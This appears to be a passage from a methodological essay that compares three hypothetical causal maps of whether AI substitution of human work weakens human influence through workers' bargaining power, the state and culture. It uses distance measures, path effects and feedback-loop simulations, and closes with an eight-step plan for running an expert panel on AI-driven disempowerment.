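| Difference per link drawn | 2/14 = 0.14 | 7/13 = 0.54 |
| Jaccard distance | 0 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Conclusion about human influence | Opposite | Same |

All three measures place X much closer to Y than to Z, yet X and Z both imply that AI substitution reduces human influence, while Y implies that substitution increases it. Dividing by the number of links people drew makes the distances larger but doesn't change their order. Adding an extra penalty of 1 for opposite signs still leaves X closer to Y (3/90 = 0.03) than to Z (7/90 = 0.08).

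| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 7/30 = 0.23 | 7/30 = 0.23 | 6/30 = 0.20 |
| Centrality of A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Centrality of D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Centrality of W, S and C | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| Centrality of H | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average effect of A on H | -0.5 | +0.5 | -0.5 |

X and Y have the same density, and every concept has the same centrality in both. A researcher who looked only at these measures would conclude that the maps' authors agree completely.

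The bottom row gives the average effect over all paths from A to H, calculated as in the merger study. The combined list of links allows six paths, three through D and three that bypass it. In X, the three paths through D each have an effect of (-1) × 1 × 1 = -1 and the other three have an effect of 0, so the average is -3/6 = -0.5. In Y, the average is +0.5. In Z, only the paths that bypass D have a nonzero effect, and the average is -0.5, as in X.

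Collapsing the chains through D also shows the difference in conclusions. Without D, X has the links A → W, A → S and A → C, all negative, and is identical to Z. Y has the same three links, all positive. Five concepts have 20 cells, so the distance ratio is now 0 between X and Z and 6/40 = 0.15 between X and Y, which reverses the earlier order.

### The same conclusion, different remedies

The analysis should still include D. X and Z agree about the danger but disagree about one important remedy, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement about which interventions work best may matter more for decisions than agreement about the size of a risk.

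| Intervention | Human influence in X | In Y | In Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down AI substitution | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Make institutions depend more on people | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Make governments more responsive by other means | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Suppose a government required human officials to approve important decisions, so that it still needed people even where AI could do the work. X's and Y's authors would support this as a way to preserve human influence, but Z's author would see no benefit. The distance of 7/60 between X and Z therefore reflects a disagreement about policy, but it is a poor guide to their authors' views of the danger.

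All three authors would support making governments more responsive in some other way, such as through better elections. They could recommend this together without first resolving their dispute about D.

### Which link is crucial

The average effects of -0.5, +0.5 and -0.5 have a variance of 0.222. The table shows how much of that variance remains in the agreement test from the merger study.

| Link set to its mean | Remaining variance |
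|---|---|
| A → D | 0.056 |
| Any one of D → W, D → S and D → C | 0.187 |
| Any one of A → W, A → S and A → C | 0.191 |
| Any one of W → H, S → H and C → H | 0.222 |

The link from A to D is the crucial one. Its ratings in the three maps are -1, +1 and 0, which have a mean of 0. Replacing each rating with that mean changes the effects in X and Y to 0 and leaves the effect in Z at -0.5. Agreement on the mean rating would therefore remove three quarters of the variance in the effect across the maps.

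Real evidence might not lead the authors to 0, though. If all three accepted -1, every map would give -0.5 and the variance would fall to 0. If they all accepted +1, X and Y would give +0.5 and Z would still give -0.5, so the variance would be 0.222, as before. X's author would have switched to agreeing with Y's, and both would disagree with Z's author, in whose map the link from A to D doesn't affect the result.

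So research on this link might settle the whole dispute or not narrow it at all. A panel's organisers could ask Z's author in advance whether dependence would still be irrelevant if AI turned out to increase it.

### The disputed sign in a feedback loop

X, Y and Z contain no loops, but arguments about resistance do. Suppose X and Y each had a negative link from H to A, because people with more influence can slow down AI substitution. Both maps would then have three loops, one through each of W, S and C.

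In X, every loop has the sign (-1) × (+1) × (+1) × (-1) = +1. AI reduces people's influence, which leaves them less able to slow it down, so AI takes on still more work. In Y, the sign is (+1) × (+1) × (+1) × (-1) = -1. AI increases people's influence, which they use to restrain AI. The one disputed sign makes all of X's loops reinforcing and all of Y's balancing, even though the maps are identical on resistance.

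The average over paths doesn't work for maps with loops, but simulation does. If every link has a strength of 0.5, a lasting push of 0.4 goes into AI substitution, and values are cut off at -1 and 1, the maps settle at these values:

| Value at the fixed point | X | Y | Z, with the same added link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI substitution | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Human influence | -0.18 | 0.13 | -0.48 |

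Without the added link, human influence would be -0.15 in X and 0.15 in Y. The loops make the loss in X larger and the gain in Y smaller.

Z's loss is more than twice as large as X's, but Z's author isn't necessarily more pessimistic, because the chains in X have one more link and each link halves the effect. A researcher could trust the signs in this table but would need to ask the authors how large an effect they expect before comparing the sizes.

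The sign of the added link is also open to dispute. A negative link from H to A represents people's ability to resist, but Jedlička is more concerned with their motive, which may grow as they lose influence. If a loss of influence leads to revolt and the revolt halts AI, H and A fall together, so the link is positive and X's loops are balancing.

Both effects can exist at once, just as meltwater from West Antarctica can both strengthen and weaken the Atlantic circulation. People who have lost influence may be angrier but less able to resist. Two paths would make more sense than the single arrow, one through people's ability to resist and one through their willingness. Kulveit and Jedlička might then agree on both signs but disagree about which path is stronger.

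W, S and C can also affect each other. Kulveit and colleagues describe influences in both directions between the economy, the state and culture, such as lobbying, regulation and public opinion. If all six links between W, S and C were positive, they would form five more loops, all reinforcing. A loss of bargaining power could then spread to governments and culture, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. But a government that remained responsive could strengthen workers and culture through the same loops.

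### How to run a real panel

The organisers of a panel on AI-driven disempowerment could combine the methods in eight steps.

1. Agree on definitions. The experts should decide whether human influence means the influence of most people or of any people. They also need to say whether a responsive state is one that looks after its citizens or one that they can steer, and they may want a separate concept for each. Every question needs a date, because the link from A to D might be positive in 2030 and negative in 2050. The experts should also say how well aligned they assume AI to be, since Davidson's answers depend on it. Before rating any links, each expert estimates how far A will rise and how likely disempowerment is.

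2. Rate a fixed list. Six concepts have 30 possible links, few enough for each expert to rate all of them from -3 to +3. Experts should rate only direct effects, so that they don't count the same influence twice. They need separate answers for "no effect", "don't know" and "it could go either way". An open question lets them add concepts such as the ownership of capital, and the organisers can put these on the list for everyone before a second round.

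3. Repeat some items to measure noise. The organisers could ask about eight of the links again a week later, in a different order. If an expert's two answers differ only by chance, the variance of the noise in one answer is half the average squared difference between the two. Suppose that average is 1.2, so the noise has a variance of 0.6. A link whose ratings vary between experts by 0.7 may then involve hardly any real disagreement, while a link with a variance of 3 almost certainly does. A week is short enough that few experts will have changed their minds, although some may remember their first answers, which would make the noise look too small.

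4. Tabulate the signs. For each link, the organisers count the positive, negative, zero and "don't know" answers. They can then sort the links by the smaller of the positive and negative shares to find the disputes about direction. If two experts give a link opposite signs, the organisers should first check that both read the concepts the same way round.

5. Test for crucial links. The organisers should run the agreement test with several shared values, since the example of A → D shows how much the result can depend on the choice. They should also resample the panel to check that the ranking does not depend on one person. Instead of dropping everyone with a missing answer, as the merger study probably did, they could fill each gap with a randomly chosen colleague's rating, repeat this many times, and report only the links that stay near the top.

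6. Simulate the loops. Most real maps will contain loops, so the organisers have to run the agreement test on simulated results. They set a link to a shared value, run every map, and compare the final values of H. Jackson and colleagues note that standard Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to causal links, cannot directly represent feedback loops. Fuzzy cognitive maps can, but the organisers should vary the squashing function and the starting values and discard any result that depends on them.

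7. Return the top links to the experts. Two or three links are enough for one meeting. Experts on each side explain how the cause leads to the effect, and the organisers split the arrow if the explanations describe different paths. Everyone then rates the new links privately. The organisers also show the experts what their own maps predict and ask whether they believe it. An expert who doesn't should correct the map before anyone uses it.

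8. Look for evidence that would separate the experts. No society has yet gone through AI-driven disempowerment, so nobody can check a whole map against history. Jackson and colleagues recommend testing parts of a model when it is impossible to test all of it. For the link from A to D, researchers could compare strikes at firms that use AI heavily with strikes at similar firms that don't, and measure how much output each strike costs. X's author should expect smaller losses at the firms with more AI, and Y's author larger ones. For the link from D to S, they could study whether governments pay less attention to voters when a smaller share of their revenue comes from taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues suggest further measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of popular media that people create. Each expert should write down the result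 they expect, and how they would change their rating if they were wrong, before the researchers collect any data.
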